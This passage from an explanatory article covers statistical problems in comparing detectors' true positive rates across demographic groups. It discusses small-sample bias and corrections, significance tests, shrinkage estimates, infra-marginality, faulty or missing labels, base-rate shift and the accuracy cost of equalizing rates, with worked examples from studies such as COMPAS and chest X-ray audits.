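With fifty groups, a detector with the same underlying TPR in every group appears to miss almost 40% of the real cases in one of them. The standard deviation is more reliable because adding groups of the same size doesn't inflate it.

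The test set usually has a fixed size, though, so dividing it into more groups leaves fewer cases in each. Lum and colleagues simulated this by splitting 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 equal groups. All six summary measures they tried, including the gap and the variance, overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A developer could therefore conclude that a spam filter treats languages less equally than age groups only because there are more languages.

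### Correcting the variance

For the variance, Lum and colleagues worked out exactly how large the error is on average. Let $\mu_g$ be the true TPR of group $g$, $Y_g$ its observed TPR and $\sigma_g^2$ its sampling variance, the square of the standard error. The errors in different groups are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_g^2] = \mu_g^2 + \sigma_g^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\bar{Y}^2] = \bar{\mu}^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_g \sigma_g^2.$$

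The sum of squared distances from the mean, $\sum_g (Y_g - \bar{Y})^2$, equals $\sum_g Y_g^2 - K\bar{Y}^2$. Its expected value is therefore

$$\sum_g (\mu_g - \bar{\mu})^2 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\sum_g \sigma_g^2,$$

and dividing by $K-1$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \sigma_g^2.$$

The observed variance exceeds the true variance by the average sampling variance. In the example with four equal groups, the true variance is zero and the average sampling variance is 0.0064. Its square root is the 0.08 in the table.

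The correction subtracts the average sampling variance from the observed variance of the groups' TPRs, with each group's sampling variance estimated as $Y_g(1-Y_g)/n_g$. Suppose a detector finds 22, 21, 20 and 15 of the 25 real cases in four groups. The observed variance is 0.0155 and the average sampling variance is 0.0064, so the corrected variance is 0.0091. The standard deviation falls from 0.124 to 0.095. If the corrected variance is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

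A developer also needs to know how uncertain the corrected figure is, and bootstrapping is a common way to get an interval. From each group's 25 cases, the developer draws 25 at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The developer then recalculates the variance across the groups. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

But each resample adds a second round of chance error to the first. The original test set already differs from the population, and the resample differs from the test set. Lum and colleagues show that the sampling variance of a resampled TPR is

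$$\frac{2\mu_g(1-\mu_g)}{n_g} - \frac{\mu_g(1-\mu_g)}{n_g^2},$$

or 0.0125 in the example, nearly twice the original 0.0064. Subtracting the usual correction from each resample removes only about half of the excess. Their double-corrected estimator subtracts an estimate of the larger amount.

To check it, they simulated 100 groups with an average of 50 observations each and counted how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance:

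| Group sizes | True performance | Uncorrected (%) | Corrected once (%) | Double-corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.80 in every group | 0 | 0 | 99.7 |
| Unequal | 0.80 in every group | 0 | 0 | 99.3 |
| Equal | From 0.10 to 0.90 | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal | From 0.10 to 0.90 | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

When the groups were truly equal, the uncorrected intervals never included zero, so a developer relying on them would have found a disparity every time.

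Lum and colleagues then trained an income classifier on the Adult census data, with an accuracy of 87.3%, and compared its TPRs across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested a clear disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The test set had about 14,650 people, but the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of it, or about 15 people, and only those earning more than $50,000 counted towards its TPR. The classifier may still have treated the groups differently, but the test set had too few cases to show it.

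### The lowest rate and the gap

The observed worst-case TPR is biased downward for a related reason. Let $j$ be the group with the lowest true TPR. The lowest observed TPR can't be higher than the one observed for group $j$, and it is lower whenever another group happens to score below $j$. On average, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g Y_g\right] \le \mathbb{E}[Y_j] = \min_g \mu_g.$$

By the same argument, the highest observed TPR is too high on average, so the gap is too wide.

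Unlike the variance, the minimum has no simple correction, because its bias depends on how close together the true rates are. If one group has a true TPR of 0.40 and the others 0.80, another group will rarely have the lowest measured TPR by chance, so there is almost no bias. The bias is largest when all the groups have the same true TPR.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which describes a set of image benchmarks, gives a similar warning about worst-group accuracy and suggests looking at the several lowest groups instead of only one. The average of the three lowest is steadier but still biased downward. With enough data, a developer can use half of the cases to find the lowest group and the other half to measure its TPR. This removes the downward bias, but the result will be too high if the chosen group isn't actually the one with the lowest TPR.

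### Testing whether a gap is real

An audit of a video moderation system shows how a statistical test works on a small sample. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, examined MTikGuard, a published classifier that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. They rebuilt the system from its published description and compared its errors by the language of the video. The test set had 790 clips, of which 590 were harmful. Their error rates and counts give the following TPRs, with 95% intervals calculated from the counts:

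| Language | Harmful clips found | TPR (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 324 of 340 | 95.3 | 92.5 to 97.1 |
| English | 184 of 188 | 97.9 | 94.7 to 99.2 |
| Not detected | 62 of 62 | 100 | 94.2 to 100 |

The TPR gap is 4.7 percentage points, between the Vietnamese clips and those whose language the software couldn't identify. Subasi and Chudziak tested it with Fisher's exact test, which works even when some counts are very small. The test calculates how often randomly distributing the two groups' 16 misses among the 402 harmful clips would produce a split at least as unlikely as the observed one. This probability, the p-value, was 0.15. Auditors usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

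Testing only the pair of groups with the widest gap would make false alarms more likely, because the auditor picks that pair for being extreme. Subasi and Chudziak therefore tested all three pairs of groups for each kind of error and applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three and the next smallest by two. After the correction, every p-value was at least 0.44.

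The largest difference in the audit was in the FPR. The classifier flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips with no detected language and 4 of 46 in English, a difference of 8.0 points with a p-value of 0.59. One more or one fewer flagged clip among the 12 would have changed that group's rate by more than eight points. In the auditors' simulation, the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a true difference of the observed size. For that chance to reach 80%, the FPR for clips with no detected language would have had to be 45% to 50%.

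Subasi and Chudziak did find a significant difference between Vietnamese and English clips at an earlier stage of the system, where they could use all the clips. MTikGuard cuts off each clip's speech and on-screen text at 64 word fragments. Vietnamese text breaks into more fragments, so the median Vietnamese clip keeps 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the median English clip. They didn't retrain the classifier with a higher limit, so it isn't clear whether the lost text affects its decisions.

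### Real gaps that tests miss

A non-significant result in a small group is weak evidence of fairness. If a group's true TPR is 0.65 and everyone else's is 0.80, a test on 25 of the group's real cases would detect the difference only a little more than a third of the time, even with unlimited data on everyone else. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the point where statistical uncertainty exceeds the difference being measured.

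Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, suggest calculating the smallest gap that a test could reliably detect and reporting it beside the observed one. They audited models for 16 medical prediction tasks on artificial patient data, using the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. These are some of their averages:

| Groups defined by | Real cases in the smallest group | Observed gap | Smallest detectable gap | Tasks with a significant gap |
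|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance | 3 | 0.70 | 1.02 | Not tested |
| Race | 9 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 123 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

The age gap was never significant, but the test could reliably detect only gaps at least three times as large. For race and insurance combined, the smallest detectable gap is above 1, the largest possible difference between two rates. The calculation is rough, and several gaps below their detectable size were significant in every task. Still, it helps an auditor judge whether a nonsignificant result came from a test that could detect small gaps or from one that had little chance of detecting any.

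*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) compares two rules for handling groups in this second position, given a required minimum performance $c$. The optimist presumes the detector is fair and rejects it only if the upper end of some group's interval is below $c$. The pessimist presumes it is unfair and accepts it only if the lower end of every group's interval is above $c$. Suppose the required TPR is 0.75 and a group's observed TPR is 0.80. With 25 real cases, the paper's interval runs from 0.67 to 0.93, so the optimist accepts the detector and the pessimist rejects it. The pessimist would need about 170 cases to accept the same observed rate.

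The pessimist's rule suits cases where missing a disparity would do serious harm, and it gives the developer a reason to collect more test data. However, it may be impossible to satisfy when there are many groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups in Europe using a modest list of attributes, including nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

Some researchers avoid the problem by giving small groups less weight. In an influential version, Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's shortfall by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues criticize this weighting. If the limit is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population passes even if the detector gets every member wrong. Collecting more data about a small group can also turn a pass into a failure, because the group then makes up more of the sample.

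*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a measure with a milder form of the same problem. It compares each group with everyone else and counts only the part of the difference beyond the confidence interval. This stops developers from sacrificing accuracy to remove differences that are only noise, but a developer could improve the score by testing fewer people. If one group has an observed TPR of 0.65 and a very large comparison group has 0.80, the difference counts as about 0.10 when the first group has 400 real cases and as zero when it has 25.

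### Borrowing from other groups

An alternative is to combine a small group's result with information from the others. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) adapt a method from survey statistics to AI systems that developers test on many kinds of task with few graded examples of each. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

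$$\gamma_g Y_g + (1-\gamma_g)\,m, \qquad \gamma_g = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma_g^2},$$

where $m$ is the average across groups and $s^2$ is the true variance between them. Suppose the average TPR is 0.80, the true standard deviation is 0.05 and a group has an observed TPR of 0.60. If its standard error is 0.08, the estimate is 0.74. If its standard error is 0.02, the estimate is 0.63.

Kawano and colleagues tested more elaborate versions on a language model benchmark and on graded conversations with AI systems, where they knew every true answer. Their estimates were closer to the truth than estimates made from each category's data alone. *SureMap* (2024) applies a similar idea to organizations that use the same model, so that each can improve its estimates with summary results from the others.

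These methods reduce the average error over all groups, but they can overstate the TPR of the most disadvantaged group. If the group in the example really had a TPR of 0.60, the estimate of 0.74 would conceal most of its disadvantage. An auditor who uses such estimates should also publish the unadjusted rates.

### What to report

A useful report gives each group's TPR, the number of real cases used to calculate it and a confidence interval. The usual interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails in very small groups. If a detector finds five out of five real cases, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1. The Wilson interval, which Subasi and Chudziak used for their FPRs, runs from 0.57 to 1 in this example. The software described in *meval* (2025) uses Wilson intervals for the TPR.

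Bootstrapping doesn't help here, since resampling five successes always gives five successes. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compared the share of people that a classifier flagged in a group of two with the share it flagged among everyone else. The usual method and the bootstrap both put the difference between −0.204 and −0.192, a misleadingly narrow interval for a group of two. A Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible rates and updates it with the data, gave an interval from −0.190 to 0.488. Ferrara and colleagues use the Bayesian method whenever any of the relevant counts is below 30.

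The auditor should also report how many groups and measures they compared, including those that showed no disparity. Ferrara and colleagues warn that an auditor could otherwise hide a real disparity by choosing a favourable measure. If a group has too few cases to support a conclusion, the auditor should report the result as unresolved, not as a pass.

The report should also explain how the auditor chose the cases, because intervals account only for random sampling error. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that comparisons between groups may be invalid when the data come from a biased selection. Kawano and colleagues showed the effect of biased selection using users' ratings of AI responses. They made rejected responses about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were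 random. Larger samples didn't reduce the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

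## Why true positive rates differ between groups

A TPR gap can have several causes, even when an auditor has enough real cases to rule out chance. The score may be less informative for one group, or risk may be distributed differently in the two groups. The labels may be wrong or missing. Base rates may also have changed since the developer tested the detector. The right response depends on the cause, and some gaps aren't caused by a fault in the detector.

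### Less informative scores

Suppose a group has 200 members, 50 with a risk of 0.9 and 150 with a risk of 0.1. About 45 + 15 = 60 of them are real cases, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 finds 45 of them, which gives a TPR of 0.75. If the detector lacks the information to distinguish the two subgroups, it can do no better than give everyone the base rate, 0.30, as a score. The scores are still calibrated, because three in ten people with a score of 0.30 are real cases, but nobody reaches the threshold, so the TPR is zero.

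Poor information can also raise the TPR. If 150 members had a risk of 0.9 and 50 had a risk of 0.1, the uninformed detector would give everyone a score of 0.70 and flag them all. The TPR would rise from 0.96 to 1, and the FPR from 0.25 to 1. A higher TPR therefore does not prove that the detector works better for a group.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes how a bank could use poor information to discriminate. The bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But the bank can still use them to reject nearly all Black applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods, including those who would repay.

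More often, a developer does this accidentally by leaving out an important predictor or training on too few examples from one group. A feature may also predict the outcome well in one group and badly in another. Zhang and colleagues add that some tasks are simply harder for some groups. Older patients often have several illnesses at once, which makes their X-rays harder to classify.

The same score can also correspond to different risks in different groups. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 without taking gender into account. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A shared threshold therefore flags women at a lower actual risk than men, which raises the women's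 TPR. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend including gender in the model, as the state of Wisconsin does.

Comparing AUC across groups is a rough way to check whether a score is less informative for one group, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of violent reoffending in Broward County, and its AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. The model ranked people about equally well within each group, but its FPR was much higher for Black defendants.

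### Equal risks, unequal rates

A detector can treat people with equal risks identically and still have a TPR gap. Suppose that groups A and B (not the earlier pair) each have 200 members, the detector knows everyone's risk exactly, and the threshold is 0.5 for everyone:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 people at risk 0.9 | 100 people at risk 0.6 |
| Not flagged | 100 people at risk 0.3 | 100 people at risk 0.4 |
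| Real cases | 90 + 30 = 120 | 60 + 40 = 100 |
| TPR | 90/120 = 0.75 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| FPR | 10/80 = 0.125 | 40/100 = 0.40 |

If person $i$ has risk $r_i$ and the threshold is $t$, a large group's TPR is close to

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, r_i > t} r_i}{\sum_i r_i},$$

the flagged members' share of the group's total risk. It depends on how far people are from the threshold, even though moving someone from 0.6 to 0.9 changes nothing about how the detector treats them. To close the gap by finding more cases in B, the operator would have to flag people at risk 0.4, most of whom are not real cases, so accuracy would fall.

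Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the decision threshold. A decision maker who held one group to a different standard would treat equally risky people differently there. Rates such as the TPR and precision average over people on one or both sides of the threshold, including those far from it.

The problem first came up in tests of human decisions. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed between groups. If police searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the police may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. The outcome test is now one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024).

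Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, credit Ayres (2002) with the first detailed discussion of the outcome test's weakness. In their example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers, although the officers apply the same standard to both.

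Simoiu and colleagues developed a test that estimates the search thresholds and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. They found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice as well as in theory. Two years later, Corbett-Davies and Goel extended the argument to every measure based on the confusion matrix, including false positive rates, false negative rates and the TPR.

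### Base rates and the direction of the gap

Groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions, because a group's average risk is its base rate. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants for violent offences, compared with 12% of white defendants.

Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proved that the direction of the gap is predictable in many such cases. The proof requires that a given score mean the same risk in both groups, with higher scores meaning higher risk. It also requires that, as the score rises, people with that score become steadily more common in one group relative to the other. Under these conditions, the group with the higher base rate has a higher TPR and FPR at every threshold that doesn't flag everyone or no one.

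Camp also proved that the differences can't both be small. If the base rates are 0.40 and 0.20, either the second group's FNR is at least twice the first's, or the first group's FPR is at least 0.80/0.60 = 1.33 times the second's. Both conditions hold approximately for COMPAS scores, which helps explain why the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS had a higher FPR for Black defendants and a higher FNR for white defendants.

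But base rates alone don't determine the gap. If half of one group has a risk of 0.9 and half has a risk of 0.1, while another group is split evenly between 0.6 and 0.4, both groups have a base rate of 0.50. With a threshold of 0.5, their TPRs are 0.90 and 0.60. These groups don't meet Camp's second condition, because the first has more people at both extremes of risk.

A change in who enters the data can also hide a gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start pursuing minor drug crimes in a way that mostly affects Black people. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so the courts release them before trial, and the FPR for Black defendants falls. The TPR can fall in the same way. If 100 people with a risk of 0.1 join group A, they add ten real cases, all of which the detector misses. A's TPR falls from 0.75 to 0.69, and the gap with B shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09, although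 the detector treats everyone as before.

### How much of this is really about risk?

Groups A and B in the example differ in more than risk. The score also separates real cases from non-cases much better in A, where the AUC is 0.81, than in B, where it is 0.60. B's members may be hard to tell apart by any means, or the detector may lack a feature that would split them into people with a risk of 0.9 and people with a risk of 0.1.

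"True risk" always means risk given certain features. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the spread of a group's risks around its base rate depends entirely on which features the developer uses, and they add that available data usually limit the choice. Even so, different risk distributions don't fully explain a TPR gap until someone has checked whether better features would change those distributions.

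### Adjusted TPR

Hegarty, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences*, propose an adjusted TPR that removes the effect of differing risk. It estimates what a group's TPR would be if its risks were distributed as in a chosen reference group. Any remaining gap should then reflect differences between groups in how likely people with similar risks are to be flagged.

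The auditor first estimates the actual risk at each score in each group from observed outcomes. Each person then gets a weight according to how common their risk is in the reference group:

$$w_g(r) = \frac{\text{share of the reference group at risk } r}{\text{share of group } g \text{ at risk } r}, \qquad \text{adjusted TPR}_g = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ flagged}} w_g(r_i)\, r_i}{\sum_i w_g(r_i)\, r_i}.$$

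Suppose the reference group has 100 people at each of three risks, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and a second group has 50 people at 0.8, 50 at 0.6 and 200 at 0.2. The second group's weights are then 2, 2 and 0.5. If the detector's scores equal the risks and the threshold is 0.5, the second group's TPR is (40 + 30)/110 = 0.64 before adjustment and (80 + 60)/160 = 0.875 after adjustment, which matches the reference group's TPR.

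Now suppose the detector underestimates risk in the second group and gives its members at risk 0.6 a score of only 0.45:

| | Unadjusted TPR | Adjusted TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Second group, accurate scores | 0.64 | 0.875 |
| Second group, some risks underestimated | 0.36 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the adjustment reduces the gap from 0.51 to 0.375, and the rest comes from the detector's mistake.

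Hegarty and colleagues tested the method in simulations where the relationship between score and risk differed between groups in various ways. They also applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within six months, so that doctors can refer them to palliative care in time. *Can a 5-to-90-day Mortality Predictor Perform Consistently Across Time*, a study of a similar alert, warns that equalising unadjusted TPRs can cause patients in groups with lower death rates to trigger alerts at a lower risk of death. Clinicians might then lose trust in the alerts, or use scarce time on patients with less urgent needs.

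The adjustment has a serious limitation, though, because it cannot detect that a score is uninformative for one group. If the scores are calibrated in both groups and everyone faces the same threshold, the adjusted TPRs are always equal, because after weighting the formula depends only on the threshold and the reference group's risks. The bank that scores people by neighbourhood would therefore pass. Adjusted TPR can detect that the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. An auditor could also find this by checking calibration in each group, but adjusted TPR shows how much it matters at the threshold in use.

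The result also depends on the reference group. In the last row of the table, using the second group as the reference would make the adjusted gap 0.27 instead of 0.375. The method also requires the groups' risks to overlap. It can't compare groups A and B from the earlier example, since nobody in B has a risk of 0.9 or 0.3. Where overlap is slight, a few people get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable.

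### Wrong labels

Both versions of the TPR rely on labels to identify the real cases. Zhang and colleagues checked the "No Finding" labels in their chest X-ray benchmark, where a positive is a scan with no sign of disease. A program had assigned these labels by applying rules to radiologists' written reports. For the check, a radiologist read 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "No Finding", without seeing the X-rays or any other information about the patients.

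The label was correct for only 64.1% of the reports. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age. It was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80, for whom the classifiers also performed worst. Faulty labels may therefore explain part of the age gap. Older patients' reports are also harder for both the radiologist and the program to label. Because the sample contained only reports that already had the label, it doesn't show how many healthy scans the program missed.

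A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If a share $c$ of the labelled positives are real, and the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, then

$$\text{measured TPR} = c \times \text{TPR} + (1-c) \times \text{FPR}.$$

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20 in two groups, but 80% of the positive labels are correct in one group and 50% in the other. The measured TPRs are 0.76 and 0.55, a gap of 0.21 that comes entirely from the labels. If the detector was trained on the same faulty labels, it may reproduce their errors, and the measured TPR may be too high.

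Zhang and colleagues also evaluated the classifiers against outcomes that hospitals record more reliably, such as whether the patient survived or went home within ten days. Among patients with the same predicted chance of a healthy scan, long stays were more common in some age groups than others. It isn't clear whether this reflects biased labels or the different care that older patients need.

### Cases nobody looked for

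A missing label is harder to notice than a wrong one. If a hospital never diagnoses a patient's disease, the patient doesn't count as a real case and so doesn't enter the TPR's denominator. Suppose two groups each have 100 real cases, of which doctors diagnosed 90 in one group and 60 in the other. A detector finds 80% of the diagnosed cases in both groups, but only 20% of the undiagnosed ones, which tend to look less typical:

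| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed cases found | 72 of 90 | 48 of 60 |
| Undiagnosed cases found | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| Measured TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Actual TPR | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The detector appears to satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, and the eight undiagnosed cases it finds in the second group count as false positives. Missed diagnoses like these are a realistic concern. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients in US emergency departments are less likely than white patients to get diagnostic imaging, even after adjustment for other differences.

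In criminal justice, the missing cases are people whose offences never led to an arrest. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor drug crimes. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crimes instead, where researchers believe the bias is smaller. In hiring, *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) points out that an employer learns how well candidates perform only after hiring them. If the employer hires exactly the people a detector flags, every candidate known to perform well was flagged, so the measured TPR is 1 in every group.

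Treatment can also remove real cases from the data. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) distinguishes the outcome a person had from the outcome they would have had without treatment. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would become seriously ill without treatment, and a detector flags 80 in each. In the first group, doctors treat 40 of the flagged patients and prevent the illness. Only 60 people in this group then become ill, 40 of them flagged, so the measured TPR is 0.67. In the second group, nobody gets treatment and the measured TPR is 0.80, so the detector appears to work worse for the group that received more help.

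Researchers rarely have a complete remedy and sometimes state an assumption instead. The lung cancer screening study *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)* compares TPRs for Black and white participants and explicitly assumes that the data represent the real population and were collected without bias. An auditor can test part of such an assumption by examining a random sample of undiagnosed people whom the detector didn't flag, though this is expensive when real cases are rare.

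### Base rates that change after deployment

A hospital may equalise TPRs on data from 2019 and find by 2023 that the disease has become much more common in one group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that the TPRs stay the same if, within each group, the proportion of real cases changes but the detector's inputs have the same distribution as before among real cases and among non-cases.

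Under that condition, the scores of real cases in each group have the same distribution as before, so the same share of them lies above the threshold. The FPR and AUC stay the same for the same reason. Other measures change, including the share of people flagged. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, that share rises from 0.17 to 0.24 when the base rate rises from 0.10 to 0.20. If the base rate changed in only one group, a detector that satisfied demographic parity would probably stop doing so.

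This is consistent with the earlier finding that TPRs depend on the distribution of risk, because the two results hold different things fixed. If group A gains 200 people at risk 0.3, its base rate falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and its TPR falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The risk of people with given features stays the same, but the mix of people changes. A larger share of the real cases now have low scores, which violates Asiaee and Aryan's condition. The condition can also fail for a disease if the new cases are milder and harder to detect than the old ones.

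The score threshold also has to stay the same. Suppose group B's base rate halves from 0.50 to 0.25, and real cases and non-cases look the same as before. Its 200 members now include 50 real cases, 30 with a score of 0.6 and 20 with 0.4. Of the 150 non-cases, 60 have a score of 0.6. With the old threshold, the TPR is still 30/50 = 0.60.

But a score of 0.6 now means a risk of only 30/90 = 0.33. If the developer recalibrates the scores and keeps flagging only people whose risk is above 0.5, the detector flags nobody in B, so B's TPR falls to zero. Recalibration is often sensible, but the developer then needs to measure the TPRs again.

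### Two scenarios that data can't tell apart

Hardt and colleagues use two scenarios to prove that even an auditor with perfect labels, unlimited data and a stable population can't always tell whether a gap is unfair.

In the first, one feature depends only on a person's group, such as the language their family speaks at home. Another, such as their financial record, depends on whether they would repay a loan and has no other connection to their group. Using only the financial record would seem fair, and it satisfies equalized odds. But because repayment rates differ between the groups, the lender can predict repayment more accurately by also using the language, and so judges people partly by their group.

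In the second scenario, repayment depends only on a person's wealth, and one group is wealthier. A score based on wealth doesn't use group membership, but it violates equalized odds. To satisfy the requirement, the lender has to adjust the score by group.

Hardt and colleagues choose numbers that make the scenarios match exactly. They write $A = 1$ or $-1$ for the two groups and $Y = 1$ or $-1$ for people who would or wouldn't repay. In the first scenario, the odds that someone repays are $e^{2A}$ based on their group alone. The financial record $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus random noise from a standard normal distribution, and knowing it multiplies the odds by $e^{2X_2}$. The odds are therefore

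$$e^{2A} \times e^{2X_2} = e^{2(A + X_2)},$$

and the best score is $A + X_2$. In the second scenario, wealth $X_3$ has the same distribution in each group as $A + X_2$ had in the first, and the odds of repayment are $e^{2X_3}$. The best score is now $X_3$, and it has exactly the same relationship to repayment and group as before.

The base rates are 0.88 and 0.12, and a threshold of zero on the best score corresponds to an even chance of repayment. The resulting rates are the same in both scenarios:

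| Score | TPR, $A=1$ | TPR, $A=-1$ | FPR, $A=1$ | FPR, $A=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Adjusted for equalized odds | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

No test that uses only labels, scores and groups can show whether the lender is profiling people by group or looking at their wealth. This applies to the TPR gap, worst-case TPR, the standard deviation of TPR, calibration and adjusted TPR. Even seeing the features wouldn't settle the question unless the auditor knew what they meant or how they came about.

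### Why a gap still deserves investigation

Some critics conclude that TPR gaps provide almost no evidence about fairness. Camp considers their ability to measure unfairness extremely limited where groups' risks differ, but also warns against using this result as an excuse not to check how a detector affects each group. A gap can also come from poor features, miscalibration or faulty labels, all of which a developer may be able to fix. Nobody can know that a gap comes from differing risk without ruling out these causes, and Hardt and colleagues' result implies that doing so requires knowing how the data arose.

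Differences in risk may themselves result from injustice. *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk* (2023) compares a mortality model's performance by race, insurance and other characteristics, and notes that performance may vary because forces such as racism affect people's health, their care and the data about them. If patients in one group can't see a doctor regularly, their records may contain fewer warning signs. Their estimated risks would then cluster in the middle, like group B's, and the detector would miss more of these patients.

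Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination contributes to the different rearrest rates in Broward County. But they argue that calling an algorithm unfair for accurately measuring an existing difference would be misleading, and that changing the scores may not improve anyone's life. This is a good argument for keeping the risk estimates accurate, but people still have to decide how to use them. A hospital could leave the scores alone and still offer more scans or check-ups to a group whose illnesses it tends to miss. Corbett-Davies and Goel also allow that different thresholds may be justified in some cases, for example if lending more to one group would improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

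## When equal true positive rates cost accuracy

Giving groups different thresholds usually adds errors. If a detector's scores equal each person's true risk, the rule with the lowest expected loss uses one threshold for everyone, and a requirement that moves the thresholds apart can only raise that loss. But trained detectors only estimate risk, and if their training labels are biased, requiring equal TPRs can make them more accurate.

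### The cheapest rule

Suppose a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$ and a miss costs $c_{FN}$. A person with risk $r$ is a non-case with probability $1-r$, so flagging them costs $(1-r)\,c_{FP}$ on average, while letting them pass costs $r\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$r > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 if both errors are equally bad and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The formula doesn't include group membership, so the threshold is the same for everyone as long as each type of error does the same harm in every group. If a miss does more harm in one group, that group's threshold is lower even without a fairness requirement.

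*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) derives the same rule for bail. If the cost of detaining one person is a fraction $c$ of the benefit of preventing one violent crime, a court gains from detaining exactly those people whose risk of violent crime exceeds $c$.

### Adding the equal-TPR constraint

To require equal TPRs, a developer can put a price $\lambda$ on the amount by which group A's TPR exceeds group B's, and adjust the price until the difference disappears. If A has $P_A$ real cases, flagging a person in A with risk $r$ raises A's TPR by $r/P_A$ on average, which adds $\lambda r/P_A$ to the cost. Flagging a person in B saves $\lambda r/P_B$. Comparing the costs of flagging and not flagging as before gives

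$$r > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN} - \lambda/P_A} \;\text{ in A,} \qquad r > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN} + \lambda/P_B} \;\text{ in B.}$$

Requiring equal TPRs lowers accuracy unless a single threshold already produces them. Otherwise, one group's threshold goes up and the other's goes down. A group with many real cases has a larger $P$, so its threshold moves less. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) explains that such differences arise because small shifts in a large group preserve more accuracy.

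Take groups A and B from the previous section's example of infra-marginality. Each has 200 members, split evenly between risks of 0.9 and 0.3 in A and between 0.6 and 0.4 in B. Errors are equally bad, so the best single threshold is 0.5. The operator can equalise the TPRs in two simple ways:

| | TPR in A | TPR in B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.75 | 0.60 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
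| Raise B's TPR | 0.75 | 0.75 | 40 | 87.5 | 127.5 |
| Lower A's TPR | 0.60 | 0.60 | 56 | 80 | 136 |

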